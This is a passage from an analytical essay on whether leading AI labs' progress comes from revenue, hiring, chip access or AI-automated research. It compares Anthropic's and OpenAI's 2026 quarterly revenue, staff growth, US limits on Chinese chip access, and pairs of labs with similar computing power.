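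The commercial loop is also imperfect, because serving customers takes chips away from research. OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between the two in 2025, whereas research had the larger share in 2024. Some of the leader's money also goes to its competitors. Sacra reports that Anthropic has committed to pay Google at least $121.3 billion for hosting, and that spending helps to fund the maker of Gemini.

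### What Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue shows

Benjamin Todd treats revenue as a kind of benchmark because it is hard to game. By this measure, the two labs together seemed to be accelerating, as their combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of about eightfold in early 2026.

Some of that acceleration comes from adding together two companies that grow at different rates. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's about 3.4-fold since each passed $1 billion a year. If both rates had stayed constant, combined revenue would have grown 4.4-fold in 2025 and 5.4-fold in 2026, because Anthropic started 2026 with a larger share of the total.

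Todd therefore proposed a test. If Anthropic still grew tenfold a year once it was larger than OpenAI, AI revenue as a whole would be accelerating. If its growth slowed towards OpenAI's rate, Anthropic had mostly been taking market share. The first evidence came from the third quarter of 2026.

| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Combined growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | About $5.7 billion | |
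| Second | $11.6 billion | About $6.7 billion | 75% |
| Third | $17.0 billion | About $10 billion | 48% |

Growing tenfold in a year requires growth of about 78% a quarter. Anthropic grew 144% in the second quarter but only 47% in the third, almost the same as OpenAI. Together they were then growing at a rate of 4.8-fold a year, the same pace as in 2025. By Todd's test, the surge in early 2026 looks temporary, though OpenAI was growing well above its old rate.

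One quarter of data is weak evidence, and Anthropic and OpenAI count revenue differently. When a customer buys through a cloud platform, Anthropic records the full price, while OpenAI records only its share. Price cuts also cost Anthropic about $600 million between the two quarters, and Mowshowitz mentions claims that summer is a slow season.

You and Bye give another reason not to infer much research progress from sales. A product can keep spreading long after it stops improving. ChatGPT helped OpenAI's revenue grow more than tenfold in 2023, and growth then fell to threefold. Coding agents may have set off a similar burst of growth when they became good enough in late 2025.

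Todd's other economic sign is the price of chips, which people should bid up if the AI workers running on them become much more valuable. Renting an H100 cost around $2 an hour in the spring of 2026. Rental prices had usually fallen about 30% a year, but they had just risen 30% in four months. Anthropic's expensive short-term contracts suggest that chips were still scarce in the autumn. But demand from paying customers would raise prices just as much as demand from automated research, so chip prices don't distinguish between the two loops.

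### Customers who switch and investors who wait

The commercial loop can secure a lasting lead only if customers stay, and they seem to switch quickly. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, quotes a *Financial Times* report that the July launch of GPT-5.6 had lifted OpenAI's sales after a slow start to the year. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's weaker third quarter partly to customers who disliked several of its Opus models and were impressed by Astra.

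Claude Code's head start was short. OpenAI followed with a command-line agent within about two months and a cloud-based one in May 2025. Anthropic took much longer to turn that head start into large revenue. Its spending commitments now total about $895 billion and run as far as 2045, so it will still have to pay for the chips if customers leave.

A lab with weaker sales can also raise money from investors. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter was about $10.9 billion on revenue of about $10 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026). Investors were still putting money into the company at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports. Anthropic's business brought in $6.6 billion more cash than it used in the first nine months of the year.

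*Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the two labs' best public models were tied at about 174 on Epoch's index by late November. Anthropic was earning at an annual rate of $81 billion, and OpenAI was heading for about $70 billion. So far, Anthropic's higher revenue hasn't produced a lasting lead in capability. Most of the chips it has ordered will arrive later, and revenue may then have a stronger effect on capability.

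The commercial explanation fits Chinese developers even less well. The six leading ones earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Yet their lag shrank in the first half of 2026, when it should have grown steadily if revenue decided the race. Distillation may have helped, and a company like Alibaba can pay for AI research with money from its other businesses.

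### Hiring and job changes

Anthropic had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). If its research staff grew in proportion, hiring multiplied its research labour by 5.6, more than twice the 2.5-fold gain that Kwa estimated from Claude's code. The researcher who told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor may have been right.

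But the proportion is a guess, and a company whose revenue is growing this fast also hires a lot of salespeople. New researchers also take time to become useful. As with chips, hiring can explain a faster pace only if hiring itself sped up. A fair comparison between labs would need to count only the researchers at each.

Hiring also spreads ideas, because people who move between labs take what they know about training models with them, including their old lab's methods. At least four in five of Anthropic's employees in September 2026 had joined since the end of 2024, some of them from other labs.

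Rival labs have a strong incentive to hire researchers who know how to get more out of the same chips. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.2 billion on staff and $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure. A researcher who could make the chips 10% more productive would be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a lab with costs like these. Such hiring could be one reason other labs needed only a few months to build reasoning models after OpenAI's o1. Followers can also buy the leaders' coding agents, which spreads the gains further.

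Automation might eventually reduce how much knowledge spreads when staff move between labs. A lab that does more of its research with AI agents has fewer people who can take its secrets to a competitor. Its lead might then last longer even if the agents didn't make its research any faster.

### Limits on China's access to chips

In November 2026, a new US rule restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. By the same rough calculation, a lab that lost half of its computing power would end up about 3.5 points lower than it otherwise would. That equals three months of progress, or about two thirds of Kimi K3's lag in July. The loss would build up over the next training runs.

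Comparing Chinese labs with American followers can help separate the effect of losing chips from the effect of automated research, because the rule doesn't apply to the American labs. If Chinese labs fall further behind the leaders while Meta keeps up, the likely cause is the loss of chips. If Meta falls behind at the same rate, the leaders probably have some other advantage, and better research agents would be a good candidate.

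### Labs with equal computing power

The most direct test would compare labs that have about the same computing power but differ in how much they use AI in their research. If the lab that uses AI more improves faster over several releases, computing power can't explain the difference.

Epoch's estimates for the end of 2025 suggest two possible pairs of labs with comparable computing power. The first is OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had similar amounts. OpenAI's models pulled ahead in the first half of 2026, but Google made up most of the difference with Gemini 4. The second is Anthropic and Meta, which were fairly close. Meta gained more with Muse Spark alone than Anthropic did in the whole half-year, though Meta's models started from much further behind.

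Neither pair can settle the question yet, because the comparison also requires knowing how much each lab relies on AI, and Anthropic and Google have published figures that measure different things. The labs would have to measure AI's share of their research in the same way. They would also have to report how many chips they use for research alone and when their own staff got each new model.
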